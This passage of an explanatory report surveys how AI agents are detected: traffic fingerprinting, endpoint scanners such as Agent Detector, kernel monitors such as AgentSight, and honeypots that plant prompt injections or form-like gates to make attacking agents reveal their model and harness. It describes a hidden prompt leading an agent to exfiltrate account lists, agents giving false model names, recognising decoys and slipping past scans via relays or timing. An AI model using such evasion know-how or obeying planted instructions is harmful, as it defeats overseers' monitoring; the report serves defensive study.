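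All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate at separating malicious runs from harmless ones. This figure is misleading because 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so labelling every run harmless would also have been 90% accurate. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Four caught nearly every attack on a website, because scanning a site produces unusual traffic, but missed every request to write malicious code, which looks much like ordinary programming from outside. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the strongest methods, caught 85% of the malicious runs and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. Agents produced all 3,114 runs in the study, so it does not show whether any method could find an agent among employees' other traffic.

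Two engineers at Comcast, an American internet provider, made one of the few attempts to separate agents from people on a network. In *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class*, Narayanan Nair and Kurup (2026) wanted routers to give agents' traffic priority and to check that traffic marked as an agent's behaved like an agent's. They generated artificial traffic based on Cisco's figures, so their agents had the expected pattern by design. Even so, one of the router's measures, the regularity of the gaps between packets, stopped separating agents from people once they simulated network delay.

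A real difference in traffic can also be too small to be useful. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 connections go to AI models. This is a generous assumption, since Cisco calls the current share of AI traffic negligible. By Cisco's percentages, about 90 of those 1,000 connections would send more data than they receive, but so would about 495 of the other 99,000. If a rule flagged all of these connections as AI, about 85% of its flags would be wrong. Many of the 90 correctly flagged connections would come from people using chatbots, not from agents.

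### Traffic that the observer cannot interpret

An employer could look for connections to known AI providers instead of these patterns, but a connection to ChatGPT doesn't show whether somebody is asking it for a recipe or has an agent working for them. Even if a provider shares its delivery network with unrelated services, the opening message of the TLS connection usually names the site, unless the browser encrypts the name.

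Relays hide the provider altogether. A virtual private network (VPN) sends all of a laptop's traffic through one encrypted connection, and services such as OpenRouter pass requests on to many models. Some companies send their staff's model requests through their own gateway, so an outside observer would see many people's requests mixed together, while AgentPrint needs one conversation at a time. The company itself can log the requests at the gateway before they leave.

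An agent that runs on a local model is still conspicuous on the network if it does research online, though it is invisible if it only edits local files. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard et al., 2025) found that local research agents visited 70 to 140 domains, with timing unlike a person's sporadic browsing. An observer can notice this pattern without seeing any model traffic.

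Canale and Soulis list further practical difficulties for a company. It needs equipment at a point that the traffic crosses and a trained classifier for each agent and provider. The classifier gives only a probability, and the company would still need access to the computer to match the connection to a process.

### What observers learn about people

Employers could use these methods, but so could internet providers, governments and anyone running a café's Wi-Fi network, because they can all record the same packets. Those packets can reveal what people are discussing or working on.

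Whisper Leak shows that encrypted traffic can reveal the topic of a conversation with an ordinary chatbot. McDonald and Bar Or, both of Microsoft, asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from the size and timing of the encrypted replies. They then projected the results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. For 17 of the models, an observer could find at least 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. A government looking for dissidents might accept some false alarms in order to find more. The projection is uncertain because the test included too few unrelated questions to measure very rare errors.

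AgentPrint also inferred people's occupations from the GPTs they used. A doctor, for example, might often use one for medical literature, and a programmer might use one for code. The system's top three guesses included the correct one of 12 occupation categories 73.9% of the time for simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, and 69.1% of the time for 49 real people.

The test on real people gives little evidence that GPT use reveals a person's occupation. The researchers asked the 49 participants which GPTs they would use at work and simulated the errors AgentPrint would make in identifying those GPTs, rather than recording actual traffic. Also, 33 of the participants were managers, technologists, or clerical and service workers, so guessing those three categories for everyone would have included the right one 67% of the time, though an observer would not know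 that mix in advance.

Some agents reveal much more about their users. The researchers had a language model assess 12,432 popular GPTs. It judged that use alone would point directly to a particular health condition for 110 of them, a religious belief for 159 and a political orientation for 25. An observer interested in one of these groups would need to recognise only a few GPTs.

Running the model locally does not fully protect the user either. Jeong and colleagues used the addresses that local research agents visited, and the timing of the visits, to recover over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. They could also infer up to 19 of 32 personal traits over several sessions.

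An employer that collects the data needed to recognise agents therefore also collects data that could expose what its staff ask them. Li and colleagues built their dataset to help organisations audit agents without reading private content, but they acknowledge that attackers could use the same methods to infer private activities. The employer could delete the recordings after checking them for agents, but its staff would have to trust it to do so.

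Providers can make these patterns less informative. After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random amounts of padding to their streamed replies. In a test on one model, padding lowered the area under the topic classifier's precision-recall curve from 97.5% to 92.9%. Grouping several tokens into each message was more effective for most of the models tested. Both measures would also distort the packet sizes and bursts that an employer's agent detector relies on, so protecting users' privacy this way is likely to make agents harder to recognise from network traffic.

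## Can the owner of a computer find agents among its processes?

An employer that owns the laptop can examine the machine itself instead of guessing from packet sizes. Every running program on it is a process with a name, an owner and a link to the process that started it.

### Agents that nobody approved

Staff have long installed software without asking their IT department, a practice known as shadow IT. Many now do the same with AI. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that up to a third of the 6,000 employees Lenovo surveyed at large organisations used AI tools without IT oversight. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules.

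Most of these people were probably using chatbots. Figures for agents are scarcer and mainly cover programmers. Canale and Soulis cite the security firm Snyk, which studied nearly 10,000 developer environments and found two or more AI coding tools running in 43% of them. Some of the developers' employers may have approved the tools.

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could also make shadow IT grow faster, because an agent can write and schedule scripts, and some of those scripts may call a model and create more. They model the number of unapproved items, X, from one month t to the next as

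Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

Here δ is the share of items that the organisation retires each month, φ is the share that are themselves agents, and σ is the number of new items that each of those agents creates. A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and each of them creates ρ items a month. The total grows exponentially if σφ is larger than δ. In one of the paper's illustrations, every 100 items lead to 10 more each month, while the organisation retires five. But Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so the exponential growth is an assumption. Their more modest point, that an employer can't deliberately retire software it hasn't found, is harder to dispute.

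### From launch to shell command

Suppose a developer writes a short Python script that asks a model what to do and follows its instructions. When the developer runs the script on a Windows laptop, Windows creates a process called python.exe and stores the command that launched it, the user's name and the parent process, which here is the terminal window.

The script looks up the internet address of the model's provider through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as api.openai.com into addresses. Windows caches the answer for a short time. The script then opens an encrypted connection to that address. Windows lists the connection in a table that shows the remote address and the process that owns the connection, but not the provider's name.

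The model replies with a call to run a command, for example one that lists recent changes to some code. The harness starts cmd.exe, a Windows shell, as a child of python.exe, and the shell starts git as its own child. An administrator who lists the processes at this moment will see a tree running from the terminal to python.exe, cmd.exe and git.exe. The administrator can also match python.exe to the provider's name by comparing the connection table with the DNS cache.

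When the script ends, the processes and the connection disappear. Windows keeps a record that python.exe ran, but any other Python script would leave the same record.

Commercial agents leave much more evidence behind. Canale and Soulis sort such evidence into six layers. The table shows what they found on one workstation for Anthropic's Claude Code and a home-made Python agent.

| Layer | What it covers | Claude Code | Home-made agent |
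|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Program name, install path, publisher's signature | claude.exe in a known location | Only python.exe |
| Runtime | Commands, parent and child processes, loaded code | Ran cmd.exe and powershell.exe | Ran cmd.exe |
| Network | Connections and the services at the other end | Connection to Anthropic | Connection to Anthropic |
| Installation | Installed programs, extensions and packages | Editor extension, software package, launcher script | Nothing |
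| Configuration | Settings folders, lists of tools, addresses of model services | Settings and data folders | Nothing |
| History | Records of past use | Date of last activity in its project history | Nothing |

Configuration files can reveal an agent even when it isn't running. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024, and keep a list of those tools in a file in the user's profile. The OPENAI_BASE_URL setting controls where a program sends its model requests, so an unfamiliar address there may belong to a relay.

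The amount of evidence depends on how the software is packaged. Canale and Soulis define nine classes, some of which are supporting software rather than agents.

| Class | Examples | Layers with the main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | All except installation |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop, ChatGPT's desktop app | All except runtime |
| AI code editors | Cursor, Windsurf | All except runtime |
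| Agents inside other code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | All six |
| AI browsers and browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI, Browser Use | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model and runs commands | Runtime, network |
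| Supporting software | MCP servers, relays, automated browsers | Runtime, configuration |

Home-made agents are the hardest to find, because there is no product to look for. The administrator has to rely mostly on what the script is doing at that moment and what it is connected to.

### The behavioural twin

The script keeps a connection to a remote service open and runs commands in the meantime. Canale and Soulis argue that this behaviour isn't enough for an administrator to recognise it as an agent, because any agent's program would behave the same way if it were connected to a suitable service that has nothing to do with AI.

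They write what an observer can record about a program p as

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

A program's identity is any text that names a product or service, such as a publisher, a host name or an address range. Its behaviour is everything else, including the process tree, the files it changes, and the number, timing and size of its connections. If two programs have different identities but behave identically, a detector that uses only behaviour must give the same result for both. If one is an agent and the other is not, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the other program.

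Canale and Soulis themselves call this statement trivial. Its practical importance depends on whether working agents have such twins. In one pair they built, a Python script contacts Anthropic's server every five seconds and sends a harmless command to a shell each time. Its twin does the same with PyPI, the public index of Python packages. But the first script uses an invalid key, so the server returns only an error message and no model chooses the commands, which is partly why the two scripts behave identically.

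Ordinary software can still resemble an agent. The command "npm install", which programmers use to add packages to a project, downloads files over encrypted connections and runs the packages' installation scripts in a shell. A code editor may keep several connections open while its built-in terminal runs commands. These programs differ from agents mainly in timing and volume, so a detector that ignores both is likely to confuse them with agents.

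### What would break the tie?

The name of the remote service a process connects to is the simplest evidence that could distinguish an agent from a process that otherwise looks the same. An administrator can often read this name on the computer itself, without analysing traffic. The name doesn't help if the agent connects through an unknown relay.

The timing and volume of traffic might also reveal an agent, because a package index doesn't produce an agent's cycle of large uploads, pauses and small replies. Software on the laptop could check whether each command starts just after a reply ends. Canale and Soulis accept that such a detector might work and leave it to future research. The detector might still confuse an agent with a remote-support tool, which also receives messages and runs commands in response.

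The text of the messages would be the strongest evidence. If a model's reply contains a command and the program runs that exact command a moment later, the observer has seen the loop that defines an agent. Canale and Soulis's definition of behaviour includes this text, except for any names in it. Their argument therefore applies to detectors that use only the structure of processes and connections, which are the ones they tested, and doesn't prove that behaviour can never identify an agent.

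### How Agent Detector decides

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows that relies mainly on identifying the remote service a process connects to. It has a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services. An organisation would run it every hour, and each scan takes about 0.15 seconds. It uses information that Windows already keeps and doesn't read prompts or conversations.

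Agent Detector recognises known products by details such as their names, install paths and signatures. Its main rule for home-made agents has three steps:

1. It checks each open connection for an AI service at the other end. It looks for a catalogued name in the DNS cache that matches the address, or for an address range that a provider reserves for its models.
2. If it finds one and the process is not a browser, it marks the process as connected to a model.
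3. It then looks for a shell or an interpreter, such as Python, among the process's children and grandchildren. If there is one, it reports a probable agent.

A connection to a reserved address range is enough for a medium-confidence finding. A match through the DNS cache gives only low confidence, because unrelated sites may share the address, unless the process also has a shell. When Agent Detector finds an unapproved tool with medium or high confidence, it shows a notice that the user has to acknowledge, but it doesn't block anything.

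Other rules check for local model servers, MCP servers and settings that point to unfamiliar relays. The main rule skips browsers because it would otherwise report everyone who opened ChatGPT in a tab. So if an employee booked a flight with Claude for Chrome, Agent Detector could at most find the extension on the laptop, and couldn't detect that an agent was using the browser.

### Twelve agents and nine ordinary workloads

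The test bench had 12 synthetic agents and three AI components that aren't agents on their own, such as a client that calls a model but has no tools. It also had nine benign workloads: three behavioural twins, five developer tasks such as npm install, and a script that had inherited an OPENAI_BASE_URL setting. During each test, which lasted about half a minute, Agent Detector scanned the computer three times. Canale and Soulis ran the whole bench five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's.

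They compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. The first looked for the names of known AI programs. The second flagged any interpreter that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among its descendants, and the third applied the same test to every program. The table gives the majority result of the five runs with ordinary rights.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
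|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 | Undefined |
| Interpreter with connection and shell | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Any program with connection and shell | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and npm install. They also missed an agent that used a local model and one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. On the workstation itself, the broader rule flagged the code editor VS Code and Windows Explorer, the program that displays the desktop and file windows.

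Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its reliability. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and with administrator's rights it found 11 of the 12. Canale and Soulis had also used the bench to correct the detector, after one earlier version flagged a benign workload and another missed all four agents whose providers share a delivery network with other services. The sample of 12 agents is also too small for a precise estimate of recall, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.

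Agent Detector's success with the twins follows almost directly from its design. PyPI isn't in the catalogue of AI services, so the tool never reaches its check for a shell.

A harder test, which the bench didn't include, would be a script that runs the same git commands every time and asks a model to summarise the latest changes to some code. The script connects to a model and starts other programs, so Agent Detector would probably report it as an agent, although the model doesn't choose any actions. As more ordinary software calls language models, this kind of false alarm could become more common than the kind Canale and Soulis tested.

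### What an hourly scan misses

In the main tests, the scans started seconds after the agent did, when the DNS answer was usually still cached. To test later scans, Canale and Soulis ran agents connected to OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq for six minutes, three times each. All 12 agents stayed connected throughout, but after 295 seconds Agent Detector could no longer match any of the connections to a provider. OpenAI's DNS answers last a minute at most, and Agent Detector recognised its connection for 55 seconds in one run, ten seconds in another and not at all in the third.

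An agent that keeps one connection open doesn't need to look up the name again, so an hourly scan will usually miss it. Anthropic's reserved address range avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the DNS cache. Microsoft's Azure cloud gives each company that uses OpenAI's models through it a separate host name, and Agent Detector couldn't match those names through DNS at all on the version of Windows tested.

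Agents that connect only from time to time are also easy to miss. One synthetic agent called Anthropic's server every ten seconds, closed the connection five seconds later and started a new shell for each call. Agent Detector reported it in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. Only four of those 15 scans detected both the connection and a shell. The other 11 gave the same finding as for a client with no tools.

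Agent Detector also missed an agent that had finished its work before the scan, one whose code sent requests to an unknown relay, and one inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs a separate Linux system on a Windows computer. Developers may do any of these things without trying to hide an agent.

Continuous logging could solve the timing problem. Microsoft's Sysmon can record new processes, connections and DNS lookups as they happen, and the process behind each one. Canale and Soulis suggest looking for a process that looks up an AI service and then starts a shell, but they haven't tested this rule. They also haven't tried Agent Detector on a company's laptops. All their results come from one workstation, and none of the synthetic agents did any real work, so the tests don't show how many agents the program would find on employees' laptops or how often it would interrupt the wrong person.

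Microsoft's security product Defender for Endpoint has a preview feature that finds local agents, but only those on a list of supported products. Microsoft's list includes Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw, and Microsoft says in a post about the feature that it supports more than 20 agents. The feature would not find a home-made Python agent.

### Reading the conversation on the computer

Some Linux tools can collect the text that would distinguish an agent from another program. They work from the kernel, the core of the operating system. To start a process, open a file or use the network, a program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. A Linux feature called eBPF lets an administrator run small monitoring programs that record these requests.

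*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines system calls with the agent's conversation with its model. The tool can read encrypted conversations because it copies each message just before the agent's software encrypts it and each reply just after decryption. To link replies to actions, it follows the process tree, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and checks whether file names, web addresses or commands from the reply appear in the system calls. A second language model reviews the combined record.

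In one test, a coding agent had to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send an outside server a file listing the computer's user accounts. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. Across three programming tasks, the monitoring slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

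This evidence could separate an agent from its behavioural twin, and probably from the script that only asks for summaries. But Zheng and colleagues designed AgentSight to watch agents that somebody has already chosen, and it discards system calls from all other processes. A later version of *AgentSight*, 0.2.25, has a command that lists the agents installed on the computer. The documentation for version 1.0.29, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, explains how to record Python programs, and recording them could in principle expose a home-made agent. Neither the paper nor the documentation reports a test of whether AgentSight can find one that its user didn't know about.

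AgentSight can't read every conversation either. The code editor Cursor sends its messages in a format that AgentSight's traffic capture doesn't recognise, so the tool relies on Cursor's own session files instead.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a method for finding unknown agents. Its tool searches the captured text for keywords that mark prompts and replies in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. It could therefore recognise a model conversation without being given the program's name, as long as it can capture text from the encryption software the program uses. The search might miss messages in other formats.

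AgentLoupe labels each conversation and passes the label on to the processes and files that result. In one test, an agent created a scheduled task that later opened a shell for an attacker. The system's scheduler started that shell, so it was outside the agent's process tree. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would have lost track of it, but AgentLoupe traced it to the original conversation. The evaluation covered only two such cases and didn't measure how often labels spread to unrelated activity.

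*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) marks a process that the owner has designated as an agent, without using the conversation. The mark passes to every process the agent starts, every ordinary file those processes write and any process that later reads one of those files. In the test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file that an independent monitoring program then read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs for each combination of two storage methods and two computers. It slowed a separate stress test by 0.2% to 3.5%.

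Agent-Warden can help an investigator find out what a known agent affected, but it can't discover an agent, because the owner must designate one. It can also exaggerate the agent's influence, because when a marked process ends, Agent-Warden marks its parent too, even if the parent never used the result.

Tools that capture conversations are much more intrusive than a scan of process names. AgentSight's recordings can contain prompts, replies and file paths, so eunomia-bpf warns users to treat them as sensitive. Agent Detector collects far less, but Canale and Soulis point out that its hourly findings would still form a timeline of when each employee works with an agent, which brings the employer under data-protection law.

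## Can a trap make an attacking agent show what it is?

An agent that attacks a company usually runs on somebody else's computer, so the company can't list its processes or read its messages. But the company can control what the agent finds. It can set up a honeypot containing something that a script, a person and a language model would each handle differently, then use the attacker's response to help tell which it is. With most of the methods described so far, the company only observes the attacker's behavior without testing it.

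A honeypot is bait for intruders, which can be anything from a fake password to a whole server. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so anyone who does is worth investigating. The technique dates back to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026).

### Instructions that only a language model would follow

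In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe one of the first honeypots for AI agents, which they introduced at Palisade Research in October 2024. They added prompt injections to Cowrie, an existing honeypot that imitates a server reached through SSH, a protocol for typing commands on a remote computer. The injections appear in the welcome message, the output of common commands and some of the files.

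One injection told the language model to return the command "cat8193" before continuing its task. The command was invented, so a script would be unlikely to send it. Another injection required a key with the command, the name of the first US president. A visitor that sent "cat8193 /Washington" was then asked for a poem about its original purpose and goals, which might reveal what its operator had told it to do.

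A person could read the same text and answer as an agent would, so the researchers also measured response times. Their test agents, which ran GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read the text and type an answer. Speed alone would not identify an agent, because most scripts were just as fast.

| Visitor | Follows the planted instruction | Replies within 1.7 seconds |
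|---|---|---|
| Script | No | Usually |
| Person | Possibly | No |
| AI agent | Often | Usually |

The project counts a visitor that follows the instruction as a potential AI agent, and one that also replies quickly as a confirmed one.

### Fourteen detections in 21 million attempts

The researchers ran the honeypot on ten internet addresses in various countries. They gave it tempting domain names, such as gov-defense-dev.il, and made sure it appeared in Shodan and Censys, two search engines that hackers use to find exposed machines.

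In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that attempts had passed 21 million by early 2026, with no change in the number of potential or confirmed agents.

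Even 14 may be too high. The dashboard lists only seven internet addresses for the 14 detections, and ten of the detections came from just three of them. Two of those three addresses are almost adjacent, so they may well belong to the same operator. Some of the visitors may also have been people. Reworr and Volkov suspect that one visitor, who followed the injected instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, was a human attacker.

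The count could also be far too low. The researchers set the time limit using GPT-4o, and a newer model that reasons at length before each command could easily exceed it. That model would still count as a potential agent if it followed the injection. An agent that ignored the injection would not count at all, and its log would look much like a script's. The low numbers could therefore mean that few agents attacked these servers, or that more did but ignored the injection.

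### Models that recognise the injection

The second explanation has become more plausible since 2024. Criminals use prompt injection against ordinary people's agents, so developers train their models to ignore instructions in web pages and command output. Each improvement also makes this kind of honeypot less effective. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the results by one of the project's two authors, anticipated this and said the injections would need routine updates. It argues that defenders still have the easier job, because they only need a model to respond in some distinctive way, not to do anything harmful.

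In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested a well-known injection on five newer models, including Claude Opus 5. They told agents to break into a decoy server containing the injection, which was a request to send the names of the agent's model and harness to a certain address on the server. None of the 30 runs produced the model's real name.

The injection also often exposed the honeypot. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent had already seen the word "trap" in the name of their container, which left 21. In all 21, the agent called the text a prompt injection while it was still attacking, and in 12 it then called the server a honeypot or a trap because of the injection. One agent warned its operator that the address existed to collect AI agents' fingerprints.

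However, the agents sent something to that address 27 times, usually an empty message or a made-up name. That might have been enough for a defender who only wanted to know whether the visitor was a language model, although an attacker may try any address it finds. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around office tasks by the security company PromptArmor, also reports some successful injections against frontier models from every provider. So the method has weakened, but a defender who keeps rewriting the injections may still catch some agents.

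Defenders can also use injected text to stop an agent. *Prompt Injections for Defense* (Schneier, 2026) describes how the security firm Tracebit placed forbidden requests, such as asking how to make anthrax, next to passwords stored on Amazon's cloud. Attacking models that read them often shut down. A visitor that stops after reading such a request is probably a language model, but the trick works only on models with safeguards.

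Other traps contain no instructions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky) proposes fake credentials that exploit weaknesses specific to language models, including the way they split text into tokens. Some honeypots run code on the attacker's side. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that six decoys from the security firm NebuSec did this to one attack agent in 33 of 36 laboratory runs. Pasquini and colleagues avoid this approach because it can amount to hacking the attacker back.

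### Making the agent earn the password

Investigators have sometimes needed luck to identify the model and harness behind an attack. Pasquini and colleagues report that in one campaign, the security team Unit 42 identified a DeepSeek model and the Hermes Agent harness only because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files.

The researchers' own system, Shibboleth, is meant to get this information from any agent that attacks a decoy. Its name comes from a Bible story in which how people pronounced the word revealed where they came from. An agent can get what it wants from a decoy only by taking an action that reveals something about itself.

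One of them is a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It appears to hold passwords and keys for a group of electricity substations. An attack on it goes like this:

1. The agent tries to open a session. The server refuses until the agent names the model it runs on. The real protocol lets a server ask the client's model to write text on its behalf, so the question looks routine.
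2. If the agent enters a placeholder or the name of a retired model, the server returns an error and describes the format it needs. It never gives an example, because agents tend to copy examples.
3. The agent requests the keys. The server first requires three short pieces of writing: an entry for the operators' log, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change.
4. The agent writes them and receives the keys. The defender now has a name and three samples of the model's prose.

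Pasquini and colleagues compared this decoy with the injection on the same task, using the same five models. The agents gave their real model name in 14 of 15 runs, and none of them treated the question as hostile while attacking. The researchers concede that such a requirement is not clearly distinct from a prompt injection. In practice, the decoy differs because it makes the agent fill in a form to continue, which agents are used to doing, and never tells the model to do anything outside its task.

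### How well does a gate separate two agents?

Pasquini and colleagues use the term "gate" for each action that a decoy offers, such as a login, a page request or a form. They write a gate as a function g(x₁, …, xₘ), where the x's are whatever the visitor enters and the defender records.

Some gates reveal much more than others. Let A_c be an agent with configuration c, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, and let g(A_c) be the probability distribution of what that agent enters. The gate's discriminative power is

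δ(g) = E[TV(g(A_c), g(A_c′))], averaged over pairs with c ≠ c′

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 if two agents behave identically and 1 if they never enter the same thing.

Suppose there are only two agents, A and B, and a decoy has two gates. One gate prompts for a username and the other for a log entry. The probabilities in this example are invented.

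| Gate | What the agent enters | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username | "root" | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Username | "admin" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Log entry | Starts with a ticket number | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Log entry | Starts with a time | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Log entry | Starts with a summary | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

For the username, δ = ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. For the log entry, δ = ½ × (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.6) = 0.7. If A and B are equally likely to attack, the best guess based on one answer has probability (1 + δ)/2 of being right, which is 55% for the username and 85% for the log entry.

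With 15 models, δ is an average over 105 pairs, so a gate could score high and still fail to separate two closely related models. Pasquini and colleagues never calculate δ for their real traps, because it is impossible to list the probability of every log entry a model might write. Instead, they had agents attack draft versions, asked another language model to sort the recordings without knowing which agent had produced each one, and had a third model revise the trap. Afterwards, they asked the attacking agents whether they had suspected a honeypot.

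### Naming the model

For the main experiment, the researchers ran 15 models, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and the rest in the open-source harnesses Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. Each agent got its own Linux container and one of seven tasks, such as collecting passwords or leaving a way back into the server.

Many agents gave several names, and in 32% of runs they gave at least one false name, most often that of a retired model. Thirteen of the 15 models gave the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at least once. In a separate example, Claude Sonnet 5 tried six older models' names before giving its own. The researchers accepted the first name that had the right format and wasn't on a list of commonly borrowed names. This identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for simply taking the first name.

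If an agent gives no acceptable name, the system looks at its writing. It counts short sequences of two to five characters in each text, gives more weight to the rarer ones and averages the results into a fingerprint, f. Each known model m has a template, Tₘ, which is the average of its earlier fingerprints. The system picks the model whose template points in the most similar direction:

m̂ = the m that maximises cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

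Here μ is the average of all the stored fingerprints. Adding a new model takes only a few recordings and no retraining.

The table shows how often the system's first guess was right when the agent ran in a harness that was missing from the training data. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

| Decoy | Declared name only | Writing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with substation keys | 88% | 41% | 90% |
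| Office that approves changes | 90% | 51% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | None collected | None collected |

With an unfamiliar task instead of an unfamiliar harness, the combined results were 91% and 92%.

Most of this accuracy comes from asking agents for their names, and their writing adds only two percentage points. Writing is still a useful clue because its accuracy fell by no more than four points in an unfamiliar harness, whereas the classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on clicks and timing became almost useless.

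An agent that states its name can also reveal a model that the defender has never tested. In a small trial on the open internet, an attacker said it was DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in the experiment. But the researchers could not independently verify this, and an operator can tell an agent to lie.

### Naming the harness

The harness has little influence on what the model writes, so Shibboleth uses another decoy to identify the harness. This decoy poses as a system for updating a fleet of machines and tests three things that the harness normally controls.

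The first is masking, where some harnesses hide part of any password they find in a tool's output before the model can read it. The decoy's log contains three credentials in different formats, and any one of them lets the agent go further.

| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Masked | Whole | Whole |
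| Two-part token | Masked | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part token | Masked | Masked | Whole | Whole |

If the agent logs in with the complete three-part token, it can't be running in Hermes Agent or OpenClaw, unless the model got around their masking. If it tries a shortened token, the way the token was shortened can identify the harness.

The decoy also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds. Some harnesses kill a slow command after a fixed time, and others leave it running and let the model continue. Finally, the decoy gives the agent several machines to check. When a model issues four checks at once, some harnesses run them together and others run them one by one, so the requests either overlap or arrive in sequence.

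Pasquini and colleagues wrote the rules for interpreting these signs before the test, using the source code of about twenty harnesses. The rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs, from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. In 44% of runs, the rules relied on a firm sign and were always correct. In another 47%, they relied on weaker signs, which the model could have produced itself, for example by setting its own time limit. The rules failed in six runs, three of them because the agent had sent only four to six requests.

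The result for Claude Code is harder to interpret because it was tested only with Claude Opus 5, which wasn't tested in any other harness. The rules will also need checking whenever a developer changes a harness's default settings.

### From staged attacks to real ones

The researchers staged every attack behind these percentages and pointed each agent at the decoy, so the results don't show whether a real attacker would find the decoy or consider it worth attacking. They also refined each trap using five of the 15 models in their reported results, and did not compare its accuracy on those five with its accuracy on the other ten. They had special access to Claude Opus 5, but could not use the other most capable proprietary models because those models refused to carry out the attacks.

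No people or ordinary scripts attacked the traps either, so the 90% to 92% measures how well Shibboleth tells one agent from another, not how well it tells agents from people or scripts. A fixed script is unlikely to write a sensible risk assessment, but a human attacker could paste one from a chatbot.

Contact with a decoy is informative by itself. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that honeypots produce almost no false alarms, because they have no legitimate users. Their argument is most convincing for a decoy inside a company's own network, because on the open internet, search engines such as Shodan also scan servers. The millions of visits Palisade recorded show that contact alone is very weak evidence that a visitor is an AI agent.

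Inside a network, a decoy can also catch a company's own agents. If no agent has permission to open a certain folder, any agent that opens it has gone beyond its task. An outsider may have hijacked it, an employee may have reconfigured it, or it may have gone astray by itself. An AI company could plant files that look like a model's weights and raise an alarm when anything tries to copy them. SecurityBrief UK reports that in Tracebit's tests, no attacking agent completed its route without setting off at least one decoy alarm.

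A decoy can only detect agents that interact with it. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an attacker using Claude Code against about thirty chosen organisations. An attacker like that has no reason to visit someone else's weakly protected server, so a honeypot elsewhere would have missed the whole campaign. Decoys also can't detect AI that attackers use only for preparation, such as writing malicious code that a conventional program then delivers.

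Agents may also learn to recognise decoys and leave. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 19% of the time, and 97% once its instructions described what to look for. Palisade's 14 detections therefore include only agents that found its servers, stayed and followed its instructions. To estimate how many agents are attacking computers, we would need to know what share of them would do all three.

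## How did outside researchers find unauthorised agent activity in 2026?

In 2026, researchers found far more agents by searching public records than by using honeypots. The agents had left traces on a German wiki, in a Portuguese web archive and on a site that checks suspicious links. The researchers had no access to the agents, their developer's logs or the servers the agents were trying to reach.

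### Spam on a German wiki

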